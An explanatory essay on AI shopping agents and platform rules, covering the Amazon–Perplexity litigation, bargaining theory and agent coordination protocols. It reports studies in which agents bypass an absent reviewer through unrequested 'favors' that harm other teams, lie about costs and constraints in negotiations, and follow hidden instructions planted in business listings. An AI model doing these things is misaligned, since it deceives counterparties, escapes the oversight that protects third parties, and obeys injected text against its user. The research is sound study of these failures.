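Treating the agent as a tool protects Perplexity, but it also makes the customer the one who accessed Amazon's store and broke its terms. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer for shopping with an AI browser, but it could close their account.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On September 10, the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case then continued in the district court.

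In an amended complaint filed on September 21, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, describes this as a move from hacking law towards contract law. If the new evidence concerns how far Perplexity controls the Assistant, it could also reopen the question of who enters the store.

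Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon needed no court order for this. The August ruling protects Perplexity from an injunction under two statutes, but it doesn't require any store to let agents in.

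### The case for users' agents

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that it should be much harder for a platform to turn agents away. They wrote in July, before the appeals court ruled, and they want new laws rather than a new reading of old ones. They defend three principles:

- **Delegation.** If Ana may use a service herself, she should normally be able to use it through an agent.
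- **Transparency.** Agents should identify themselves and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why.
- **Proportional restriction.** A platform may restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm. The restriction has to serve that aim, no milder measure may achieve it, and the costs must not exceed the benefits.

The argument for delegation is that the agent exercises its user's rights and claims none of its own. A relative who makes medical decisions for an unconscious patient exercises the patient's authority, so a hospital that ignored the relative would override the patient. By the same reasoning, a shop that blocks Ana's agent restricts Ana.

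An obvious objection is that a gym can stop members from lending their cards to friends. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets a workout they might otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing and would never have been a customer. This is right about the software but less convincing about the company behind it, which may earn a fee on each purchase or learn what people buy. Pattison and colleagues partly address this by ruling out agents that also collect training data for their developer, because the user didn't send them to do that.

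They accept that a platform may restrict agents to control the load on its servers, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or stop an agent from doing something that would be illegal for its user. It may also keep some places, such as support groups, for humans. They defend Wikipedia's decision in March 2026 to ban TomWikiAssist, an agent that had started editing and writing articles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check the pages. They don't accept restrictions that lock in customers' data or protect the platform from competition.

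Transparency and delegation depend on each other. Perplexity's reluctance to label its agent makes sense if the label mainly gets the agent blocked, but a shop can't treat Ana's agent better than a malicious bot if it can't tell them apart. Without a law that limits blocking, an agent that identifies itself may be easier to exclude. Where people can visit a site anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let an agent show that somebody has authorized it without revealing who.

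They think transparency is the easiest principle to put into law. A platform that secretly slows down or blocks agents while advertising full access might already be violating US law against deceiving consumers. A general right to bring an agent onto a platform would need new legislation, because American competition law rarely requires a company to help its rivals, and a platform could describe an outside shopping agent as a rival.

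### The platforms' case

Amazon has said publicly that an app that buys from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect their decisions about whether to take part. A spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which have the same duty towards restaurants. The underlying concerns are security, cost and control.

Security is the strongest of them in principle. An agent that logs in as Ana can see her addresses and past orders, and somebody who tricks it may be able to spend her money. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, which is a reason to test agents independently. It doesn't justify excluding every agent, and the evidence Amazon gave the Ninth Circuit was thin.

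On cost, some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. However, most AI traffic comes from programs that collect training data, which the three principles wouldn't protect. By one estimate, these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents working for users. Courts have sometimes accepted traffic as a harm. In 2000, one ordered an auction-comparison service to stay off eBay when its software made up about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. In the Perplexity case, Amazon's main proof of cost was the time its employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet, which they wouldn't have needed to spend if Amazon had let the agent in.

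Agents also don't look at advertisements. Pattison and colleagues doubt that this justifies banning them, since people may already use ad blockers, and suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read. A giant retailer can probably absorb the lost revenue, but a local newspaper may close before such payments arrive. In cases like the newspaper's, they would allow restrictions based on cost.

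Control is the hardest concern to separate from self-interest. Amazon complains that agents bypass the pages it designs around each customer's history, but it is also defending its relationship with shoppers. Scot Wingo, who helps retailers prepare for AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door" and not just "the back end of the internet". Ownership gives Amazon a real claim to decide how its store works, but the law has long let people view websites through software they choose, such as screen readers. Unlike a screen reader, a shopping agent also chooses what to buy, so the comparison supports access but doesn't prove that every kind of agent should have it.

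Amazon has been on the other side of this argument. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) describes a stationery seller who didn't sell on Amazon but found that Amazon had copied her listings and was placing orders in her shop for its own customers. She didn't mind at first, because the orders were real, but then people started complaining. Her experience supports Amazon's view that an agent should ask first, though it also makes it harder to believe that Amazon holds that view on principle.

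### Rules that visitors have to guess

The argument for host rules depends on visitors knowing the rules. Many communities never write theirs down, and newcomers learn them by noticing which behavior others respond to coldly. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can learn rules this way.

Two agents running on GPT-5-nano discussed difficult exam questions, and a newcomer running on the small model Gemma-3 4B could join them. Seeing the others' reasoning improved the newcomer's answers, so it had a good reason to fit in. But the two established agents followed a hidden norm, and if the newcomer broke it, it received only "No response." The researchers used 48 norms, which they made arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training. One required messages of more than 400 words, and another replaced "because" with the made-up word "brimble".

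Agents that had only a memory of the last ten discussions largely failed to follow the norms, even with a Claude Sonnet model, and their accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They did much better when the researchers added a component that looked for a norm and edited each message to fit it, though the results varied widely with the model and the type of norm.

The agents also learned rules that didn't exist. In one test, the norm required a particular symbol. The established agents also had harmless habits, such as using a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's component treated all four as compulsory. Agents that were better at following the real norm copied more of these habits, and kept copying them when the researchers penalised needless copying. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues note that children do so less when they see another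 explanation for the action or when copying has a drawback.

"Brimble" is a harsh test because a real host's rules usually have a purpose that helps an agent guess them. The copying is still worrying for users. If Ana's agent sees other customers' agents giving Ben's shop a phone number before each question, it may decide that this is the rule and give the shop Ana's number. Hosts should publish their rules in a form that software can read and tell a visitor which rule it has broken, because an agent that is silently blocked has as little to learn from as one that gets "No response."

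### Rules that agents bypass to be helpful

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that agents will follow it when it gets in the way of their work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied agents working on separate tasks in one workspace. Each agent owned some files and could edit only those. To get someone else's file changed, it was supposed to ask a reviewer, who would refuse anything that harmed other teams. The researchers sometimes made the reviewer unavailable.

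The owner of a file could still edit it, so a blocked agent could have the owner make its change without the review. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favor. Nobody told the agents to do favors, and they earned nothing for them. Across four models, favors occurred in 58.8% of runs in a simulated code repository and 95% of runs in a test based on realistic repositories.

In the shared channel, an agent sometimes asked the owner directly for a favor. An owner could also volunteer one after seeing a request meant only for the reviewer. Other teams that relied on the same files had no agent in the channel and couldn't object. On tasks designed as traps, 43.7% of completed favors harmed such a team, although there was a safe way to make each change.

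Choudhury and colleagues also describe stricter norms for such a workspace. The simplest lets an agent *j* make a change *A* only if

W(*A*) ⊆ T*ⱼ*

where W(*A*) is the set of files the change affects and T*ⱼ* is the set that *j* needs for its own task. An agent that keeps to this can't do favors at all, because a favor always touches a file outside the helper's own task. The cost is that it also prevents harmless help. A milder norm allows a change outside T*ⱼ* if a reliable check shows that it harms nobody except possibly the agent it was meant to help. Real workspaces seldom have a check that good, and Choudhury and colleagues didn't test this version. They also consider simply telling agents about damage that earlier changes caused, which may make them more careful but guarantees nothing.

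The agents in this study never exceeded their technical permissions. The host had given them permission to do something its procedure was meant to prevent, and the procedure didn't cover what to do when a reviewer was missing. A marketplace could make the same mistake if it required a moderator to approve any change to a sale but still let Ben's agent edit the order. Locking the order until the moderator returned would be safer.

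### When to obey, object or leave

A visiting agent has good reason to obey a rule that its user accepted when opening an account, since the user may be held responsible if the agent breaks it. It also has reason to obey rules that protect the site or the other people on it, even if its user never agreed to them. It has less reason to obey rules that mainly protect the host's sales, and even less if the host exempts its own agent from them.

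| Host's rule | What it mainly protects | What Ana's agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents must identify themselves | Everyone who deals with them | Obey |
| No more than one request a second | The site's servers | Obey |
| No agents in this support group | The people in the group | Stay out |
| No returns, where the law gives Ana 14 days | The host's income | Rely on the law |
| No comparing our prices with other shops' | The host's sales | Compare them elsewhere |
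| Only our own shopping agent may buy here | The host's position in the market | Leave, and tell Ana why |

The agent can ignore the rule on returns because mandatory law overrides it. It can also ignore the ban on comparing prices, because a host's authority comes from owning the place and so covers what an agent does there, not what it does on other sites.

Ana may fairly contest the last rule by complaining to the host or a regulator, or by supporting a change in the law. Her agent shouldn't contest it by pretending to be a person. That would deceive the host, Ana could lose her account, and hosts would have another reason to treat all agents as malicious. Honesty puts agents at a disadvantage for now, which is the best argument for a law that protects agents that identify themselves.

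Leaving works well when there are other shops, or when Ana can easily do the task herself. If she is buying a laptop, a ban on agents means she spends an extra ten minutes. The ban is a much bigger problem if she is blind and relies on the agent to use the site, or if the site is the only place to renew a permit. A host that is harder to do without should have better reasons for its restrictions.

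Ana can easily do without Ben's shop. His 90-day record applies from the first message, so her agent should read the shop's terms before it writes anything and stay away if she hasn't allowed a record. If she wants that particular laptop, she could write to Ben herself and offer him something in return for an exception.

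## Bargaining over which rule gives way

If Ana offers Ben something in return for an exception to one of his rules, they are bargaining. Bargaining doesn't require anyone to rank the users or judge their reasons. Each user gives up a rule only for something they value more, so both should end up better off than without a deal. But this works only for rules that a user is willing to trade.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests adapted from business school courses, express hard rules as numbers. Let u(x) be the value that a user places on an outcome x. If x breaks one of the user's hard rules, u(x) is minus infinity, so no payment can make up for it. Breaking a soft rule lowers u(x) by a limited amount, which is the rule's price. Each user also has a disagreement point, d, which is what they get if the talks fail. A deal is worth making if some outcome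 x satisfies both

u(x) > d for Ana, and u(x) > d for Ben.

A hard rule therefore removes outcomes from the bargain, while a soft rule changes what an outcome is worth.

### The price of a right of return

Suppose the laptop is worth $600 to Ana if she can return it and $500 if she can't. Ben would sell it for $450 without returns, but if he has to accept returns he needs at least $490, because some customers will send their laptops back. Neither gains anything if there is no sale. The result depends on which of their rules on returns are hard:

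| Hard rules | Prices both would accept | Price that divides the gain equally | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $490–$600 with returns, or $450–$500 without | $545 with returns | $55 |
| Ana's only | $490–$600 with returns | $545 with returns | $55 |
| Ben's only | $450–$500 without returns | $475 without returns | $25 |
| Both | None | No sale | $0 |

If neither rule is hard, Ben's gives way, because accepting returns costs him $40 and the right to return is worth $100 to Ana. Ana pays Ben $70 more than she would without returns, so each of them is $30 better off. Comparative impairment would probably favor Ana's rule too, but Ben would get nothing for giving way.

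A rule that is stricter than its user intends can be expensive. If Ben writes "never accept returns" out of habit, he and Ana each lose $30 on this sale.

Money doesn't always measure what a rule protects. If Ana were poor and could pay only $20 extra for a right of return, her rule would give way, although being stuck with a faulty laptop might hurt her far more than taking it back would hurt Ben.

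### What happens if the talks fail

Ana's disagreement point improves if another shop sells the same laptop for $530 with returns. She can gain $70 there, so she will pay Ben at most $530 with returns or $430 without. Ben won't sell for $430, so he has to accept returns to make the sale, even though his rule is worth as much to him as before. Dividing the remaining gain equally gives a price of $510.

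For the conversation record, the disagreement point depends on the default. Suppose Ana's ban on records is soft, that having no record is worth $30 to her, and that keeping one is worth $10 to Ben. If the shop may keep the conversation unless they agree otherwise, Ana has to pay Ben between $10 and $30 to agree to its deletion. If the shop must delete the conversation unless they agree otherwise, Ben would have to pay her at least $30 for a record worth only $10 to him, so he won't. The shop deletes the conversation either way, but the default determines whether Ana has to pay. Laws, host rules and connecting factors therefore still matter when users bargain, because they set the default.

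### Exaggerating a rule

These calculations use both users' true figures, but each agent knows only its own user's figures and may misstate them. If Ben claims that returns cost him $80 instead of $40, an equal division of the apparent gain gives a price of $565, and his actual gain is $75. If Ben is truthful but Ana understates what a right of return is worth to her, claiming $50, the price falls to $520 and her actual gain is $80.

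If both do this, returns appear to cost Ben more than they are worth to Ana. So the agents agree on a sale without returns for $475, and each user gains only $25. The wrong rule gives way, even though each lie would have benefited the side that told it if the other side had been honest.

Better procedures can reduce this problem but not remove it. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and seller keep their valuations private, and it is uncertain whether any price suits both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without outside money. Some narrower procedures make honesty the best strategy in theory. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) examines whether honesty remains the best strategy when language models take part.

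Claiming that a soft rule is hard is the most extreme exaggeration. The economist Thomas Schelling described in 1956 how negotiators can win concessions by making their position look impossible to change. The tactic is risky. In the laptop sale, it would cut Ben's own gain from $55 to $25, because Ana would have paid him well to accept returns.

The evidence on whether such tactics work is mixed. The agents that Pan and colleagues tested often presented their users' flexible preferences as fixed, but doing so had a correlation of only 0.08 with the payout, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Making an ambitious opening offer had a correlation of 0.39. An agent negotiating a price may therefore do better to open with an ambitious offer than to invent a hard rule, though these correlations don't show that either tactic caused the result.

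Zhu and colleagues found that when agents in PieArena negotiated over several issues, the side that lied more tended to get a slightly larger share of the gain, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation in the difference between the two sides' lie rates. Agents often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, for example, rose from 23.3% with several issues to 50.4% with price alone. The researchers suggest that arguments about a single price rely on claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and rival offers. An agent's claim that its user's rule is hard is usually just as difficult to check.

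### Four standards of fairness

Even honest agents have to decide how to divide the gain. Economists have proposed several standards, called bargaining solutions. If a and b are the two users' gains over their disagreement points, the four best-known solutions are:

| Solution | The outcome it selects |
|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product, a × b |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most that each user could have gained |
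| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whoever gains less |
| Utilitarian | The largest total, a + b |

All four solutions select Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. They are also impartial, so swapping the users' names doesn't change the result. For the laptop sale, the first three solutions give a price of $545 with returns. The utilitarian solution also requires returns, but it allows any price from $490 to $600 because changing the price doesn't change total utility.

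Bargaining solutions can select different outcomes when users can't adjust a price to even out their gains. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

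The utilitarian solution is B, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. The egalitarian solution is S, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The players' payoffs have a product of 4 in both outcomes, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have a product of 4.5. The coin toss is therefore the Nash solution. It is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because 3 to 1.5 is the same ratio as 4 to 2, the most each player could get.

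Suppose the first player's agent follows the utilitarian standard and the second player's follows the egalitarian one. The first agent chooses B and the second chooses S, so the players get nothing, although both agents are trying to be fair and agreeing on either B or S would have been better for both players.

The laptop sale becomes a game of this kind if Ben's shop has a fixed price of $492. With returns, Ana gains $108 and Ben gains $2. Without returns, Ana gains $8 and Ben gains $42. The utilitarian standard favors Ana's rule because the total gain is larger ($110 instead of $50), while the egalitarian standard favors Ben's because the smaller of the two gains is larger ($8 instead of $2). Letting the agents adjust the price would remove the clash, because Ana could compensate Ben.

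The standards also differ in how easily a user can manipulate them. Suppose the second player in the B and S game reports payoffs ten times as large, so that the outcomes appear to be (4, 10) and (2, 20). The utilitarian choice switches to S, which the second player prefers. Under the egalitarian standard, a player can benefit from reporting small numbers instead, because the standard favors whoever seems to gain least. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the scale each player uses, which helps when strangers have no common measure of value. They still depend on players comparing outcomes honestly.

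Impartial standards at least rule out some demands. If one agreement gives the players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11, the second player may prefer the second agreement, but no impartial standard would select it.

### Agents trained on different standards

Stastny and colleagues tested whether disagreements over fairness would stop trained agents from cooperating in four games. Two were social dilemmas, in which cheating is tempting but everyone agrees on which outcome counts as cooperation. In the other two, including a repeated version of the B and S game, the players could cooperate in several ways and disagreed about which was best.

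The other was a game in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. To collect a "cooperation coin", they have to step on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Each can also collect a "disagreement coin" of their own color. Always sharing the cooperation coin gives the largest total benefit. A standard that limits inequality lets the worse-off player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

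The agents learned by one of two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts for how its behavior will change what the other agent learns. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an agent learns one strategy for cooperating, based on a chosen standard of fairness, and another for punishing a partner that cheats.

In the social dilemmas, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same standard, and much worse if they followed different ones. Some tit-for-tat agents also mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. If Ana's agent made the same mistake, it would treat a sincere disagreement with Ben as bad faith.

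Stastny and colleagues then built norm-adaptive agents, which can act on more than one standard of fairness. Each agent has a list of standards it accepts as fair and begins by following one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behavior that fits none of the standards on that list.

The table shows how tit-for-tat agents scored in the coin game with several ways to cooperate. A score of 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. Where there are two scores, the result depended on which agent played which side.

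| Pair of agents | Score |
|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 0.82 |
| Both limit inequality | 0.95 |
| One maximises the total, the other limits inequality | 0.12 or 0.92 |
| One maximises the total, the other is flexible | 0.69 or 0.85 |
| One limits inequality, the other is flexible | 0.91 or 0.95 |
| Both are flexible | 0.91 |

The gap between 0.12 and 0.92 suggests that different standards don't always clash. If the player who benefits less never asks for extra coins, it doesn't matter that the other would have allowed them. The low score probably comes from the opposite case, where the worse-off player takes extra coins and the other considers this theft. Making just one of those two agents flexible raised the score from 0.12 to at least 0.69. In the repeated B and S game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

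### Flexible agents are easier to exploit

Flexibility weakens an agent's bargaining position. If one agent accepts either standard and the other accepts only the one that limits inequality, the flexible agent ends up following that one every time. In the B and S game, a flexible first player gets 2 against a stubborn opponent, even though 4 was possible. Ben could exploit this by giving his agent a list containing only his favorite standard.

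Stastny and colleagues show that better strategies can't fully remove this trade-off. If two agents have different standards, and each plays a best response to a partner who shares its own standard, neither can get more than it would under the agreement that is worse for it. In the B and S game, this limits the first player to 2 and the second to 1. If one agent did better than that, a partner who shares the other agent's standard could gain by abandoning that standard and using the first agent's strategy instead. The limit holds even when the agents can communicate.

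The agents in these experiments were small neural networks, not language models, and they knew each other's payoffs, which users' agents usually won't. The researchers also wrote the lists of standards and the procedure for switching between them, whereas language models could discuss why a standard is fair. That might help honest agents agree, but it would also give dishonest ones more chances to argue for whatever suits them.

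*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents commit to values. An agent would tell its counterparty what it cares about and which norms it will follow in a wide range of situations, instead of revealing every figure. Ben's agent might commit to never charging a customer for a fault that the shop knew about. Ana's agent could then accept a sale without a general right of return, if Ana had allowed this, because the commitment covers the risk she cares about most. Agents could look for terms that they can justify to each other as well as terms that benefit them.

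This would give agents more ways to agree than a choice between two fixed rules, but Edelman and colleagues haven't tested it. They list as an open question how to stop agents from falsely claiming to have principles. A commitment is worth little if the other side can't check it or punish someone who breaks it, so Ben's promise about faults would need to become a term of the sale that Ana could enforce.

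A fallback rule can end a deadlock without trust. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over how automated and human-driven vehicles should share a road. When both agents were aggressive, their demands could remain incompatible in every round despite adjustments. A fixed rule then divided the road in proportion to traffic density. But a known fallback becomes the disagreement point, so whoever it favors has little reason to concede anything beforehand. If Ana and Ben agreed to toss a coin after ten rounds, neither would have this advantage, but both would have to accept the risk of losing.

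### Stronger agents got better prices

The best evidence on how agents bargain for real people comes from Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026. It gave each of the 69 participants $100 to spend and had agents trade for them in four parallel markets. Participants carried out the trades from only one market, which produced 186 deals. In that market and one other, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after answering a survey about the results.

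Opus made about two more deals per person than Haiku. In sales of the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken bicycle in two markets, for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users are unlikely to catch this kind of loss by checking whether a deal looks fair, because they can't see the deal that a better agent would have made.

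Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The sample was small, so the instructions may have had a modest effect that the experiment couldn't detect.

The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from one company, trading cheap things with colleagues, which probably made them more forgiving than strangers would be. Anthropic measured prices and satisfaction, not how agents handled conflicting rules. If a stronger agent can get a better price, it may also be better at persuading a weaker one to give up its user's soft rules, but Project Deal didn't test this.

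### Agents that take the first offer

Ana's alternatives help her only if her agent looks at them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a restaurant, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating.

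A purchase that lacked any of these was worth nothing to the customer. The researchers calculated the customer's gain as

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. This is milder than a hard rule, because a failed purchase costs the customer only the price.

When the search tool gave each agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Lengthening the list from three businesses to a hundred reduced the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

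All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

An agent that habitually accepts the first proposal it receives would give up most of Ana's bargaining power. Another shop may offer the laptop for $530 with returns, but Ben doesn't have to compete with it if Ana's agent has already accepted his proposal. His rule would then prevail because his shop replied quickly.

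Some models were also easy to manipulate. Businesses in the simulation added fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all of their payments to the dishonest business. The simulation used invented data, and newer models may compare offers better. The simulation also didn't include conflicts between users' rules. A restaurant either had outdoor seating or it didn't, so its agent had no rule to give up in exchange for a higher price.

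### When both rules are hard

No bargain can satisfy two incompatible hard rules, so the agents should recognise the conflict and stop negotiating. Recent models are much better at this when the only issue is price. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each of 13 models negotiated 1,800 times against a simulated counterparty. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum. Twelve models never made a deal in those cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus made only one.

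A few models still made serious errors, such as offering a price beyond their own limit. Qwen3.6-Plus made such offers in about 2% of its negotiations. The simulated counterparty always kept to its own limit, so the test couldn't show whether two language models might talk each other into breaking their users' rules. PrincipalBench has shown that some agents give in under pressure.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues came closer to testing a conflict between hard rules. In a PieArena scenario called Site Purchase, two copies of the same model represented parties whose hard requirements were incompatible. The researchers ran it six times with each of 232 models. Only 149 models walked away every time, and many of the rest were small or old. The researchers used the scenario to screen out models that couldn't recognise an impossible deal, and didn't try other ways of resolving the conflict.

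*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) compares methods of resolving conflicts, but its agents work in teams with a common aim, so none of them has a user whose rule it would have to break. The agents had to divide up tasks and produced 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over who should pursue which goal. Letting language models settle these conflicts instead of using a fixed rule helped the teams finish 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average, depending on the model.

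No published experiment seems to have given agents of different users incompatible hard rules and compared ways of resolving the conflict. Such an experiment could test a priority ordering, a connecting factor, an arbiter and a bargain on the same pairs of rules, and count how often agents break a rule as well as how often they reach a deal. It should also include users who lie about which of their rules are hard, because a method that works well among honest users may reward lying.

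The experiment would also need conflicts that the agents can't resolve by walking away, like the one over the conversation record. If both users' rules on records are hard, the agents will break one of them whatever they do, and neither agent has the authority to choose which.

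## Declaring rules, recording conflicts and referring them to people

When neither agent has the authority to settle a clash, they need a way to refer it to someone who does. The other methods also require agents to state their rules early enough to find a clash, prove that they speak for their users, and record who decided what. Several new protocols (shared formats and procedures for messages between programs) meet some of these needs.

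### Two coding agents in one repository

The protocol closest to the problem is MPAC, which Qian and colleagues published in April 2026. A program called the coordinator runs each session and puts every change into a single order. For Alice's and Bob's coding agents, which both want to edit the same login files, a session works as follows:

1. Each agent joins by sending a greeting that lists the roles it wants. In stricter sessions it must also show a credential. The coordinator grants only the roles that the session's policy allows, so an agent can't become the arbiter just by asking.
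2. Before changing anything, each agent declares its intent: an objective, the files it will touch, a priority and an expiry time. Alice's agent lists two files. Bob's agent lists the same two and a third.
3. The coordinator compares the lists and finds the overlap.
4. It sends both agents a conflict report, which gives the category of the conflict, its severity and the agents involved.
5. Each agent marks the report as seen, accepted or disputed, and can explain its position.
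6. A participant with the role of owner or arbiter may settle the conflict. If nobody does, an agent can escalate it to a designated arbiter, and the owners then lose the power to decide.
7. If no decision arrives before a deadline, the coordinator freezes the contested files. It rejects every change to them, along with any new plan that concerns only frozen files.

Alice and Bob's conflict falls into the category of overlapping scope. The other seven categories are simultaneous edits, contradictory goals, contradictory assumptions, breach of a policy, disputed authority, damage to something another agent depends on, and competition for a resource.

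When Qian and colleagues ran this example, Alice's agent argued that its security fix was critical and should go first, and Bob's agent agreed that its own work could wait, so they didn't need an arbiter. Both agents ran on Claude, but each formed its position separately and without any built-in priority. When Bob's agent later tried to save its changes, the coordinator rejected them because they were based on an old version of the files, and the agent redid its work on the new one.

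This was an easy conflict, since both changes could go ahead one after the other. But nobody asked Bob. He probably wouldn't mind a short delay, but the record shows only that his agent agreed to one, not that Bob had allowed the agent to agree.

MPAC fits Ana and Ben's case less well. An intent describes what an agent plans to do, but Ana's rule forbids anyone to keep records. The current coordinator finds conflicts only by comparing lists of resources, so it could miss the clash between Ben's plan to store the conversation and Ana's ban, which involves no planned action by her agent. A better detector could still report the clash in MPAC's format, perhaps as a policy breach.

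### A benchmark of speed

Qian and colleagues also timed three Claude agents reviewing a change that affected three connected parts of a program. In the baseline, which represents coordination through people, the agents worked one after another and found conflicts only after finishing. With MPAC, they declared their intents first and worked at the same time.

| | Baseline | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.76 seconds | 27.38 seconds |
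| Time the agents spent deciding | 63.11 seconds | 57.13 seconds |
| Coordination overhead | 68.65 seconds | 3.02 seconds |

(The MPAC figures for deciding and overhead add up to more than the total because the agents worked in parallel.)

These figures come from a single run. Some of the gain comes from working in parallel, which agents can do without MPAC if they accept the risk of overwriting each other's work. A third test, with parallel agents and no protocol, would show how much MPAC itself contributes.

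The benchmark doesn't measure whether the agents resolved conflicts fairly or stayed faithful to their users. An agent that conceded every conflict immediately would probably make the session even faster.

### What the common protocols leave out

Most agents communicate through older, more widely used protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give another a task. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) defined messages such as proposals and counteroffers.

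*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, June 2026) checked these three protocols and two others for six functions that agents need for making decisions as a group.

| Function | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Structured argument | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent |
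| Preserving minority views | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to people | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Tamper-evident records | Partial | Absent | Absent |

Voting would be useless to Ana and Ben because they would tie one to one, so escalation and reliable records are more useful to them. MCP lets a tool ask the user for information, but Kang and Diponegoro don't count this as escalation because the protocol has no rule for when a decision must go to a person. A2A also lets an agent pause a task and ask its caller a question, according to a teaching guide from VIPS. If Ana's agent is the caller, Ben's agent can ask her side a question this way, but that doesn't send their dispute to someone they both accept.

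The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts A2A, reports that ACP merged into A2A in August 2025 and that version 1.0 of A2A added a status for tasks that an agent rejects. Ben's agent can therefore turn down a request in a standard way, but Ana's agent can't learn from the status alone which rule caused the refusal.

A2A has two features that could help with declaring rules. Each agent publishes a card, a file that describes what the agent can do, at a fixed web address. The protocol also allows extensions, which an agent can mark as required. The software definitions on pkg.go.dev include an error for callers that try to use a required extension without declaring support for it.

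Someone could write an A2A extension for record-keeping rules, which would let Ben's shop state its 90-day rule on its card. Ana's agent would read the card before sending its first message, and so before there was any conversation to record. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed an A2A extension for governance.

Reading a rule in advance doesn't show whether the other side follows it. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work, which helps protect trade secrets and users' private instructions. But *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this secrecy also makes it harder to check an agent's work and decide who is liable for a failure. The paper calls for more detailed records than A2A guarantees. Even with such records, Ana would have trouble confirming that Ben's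 shop had deleted every copy of a conversation.

### Conditions that a user can sign

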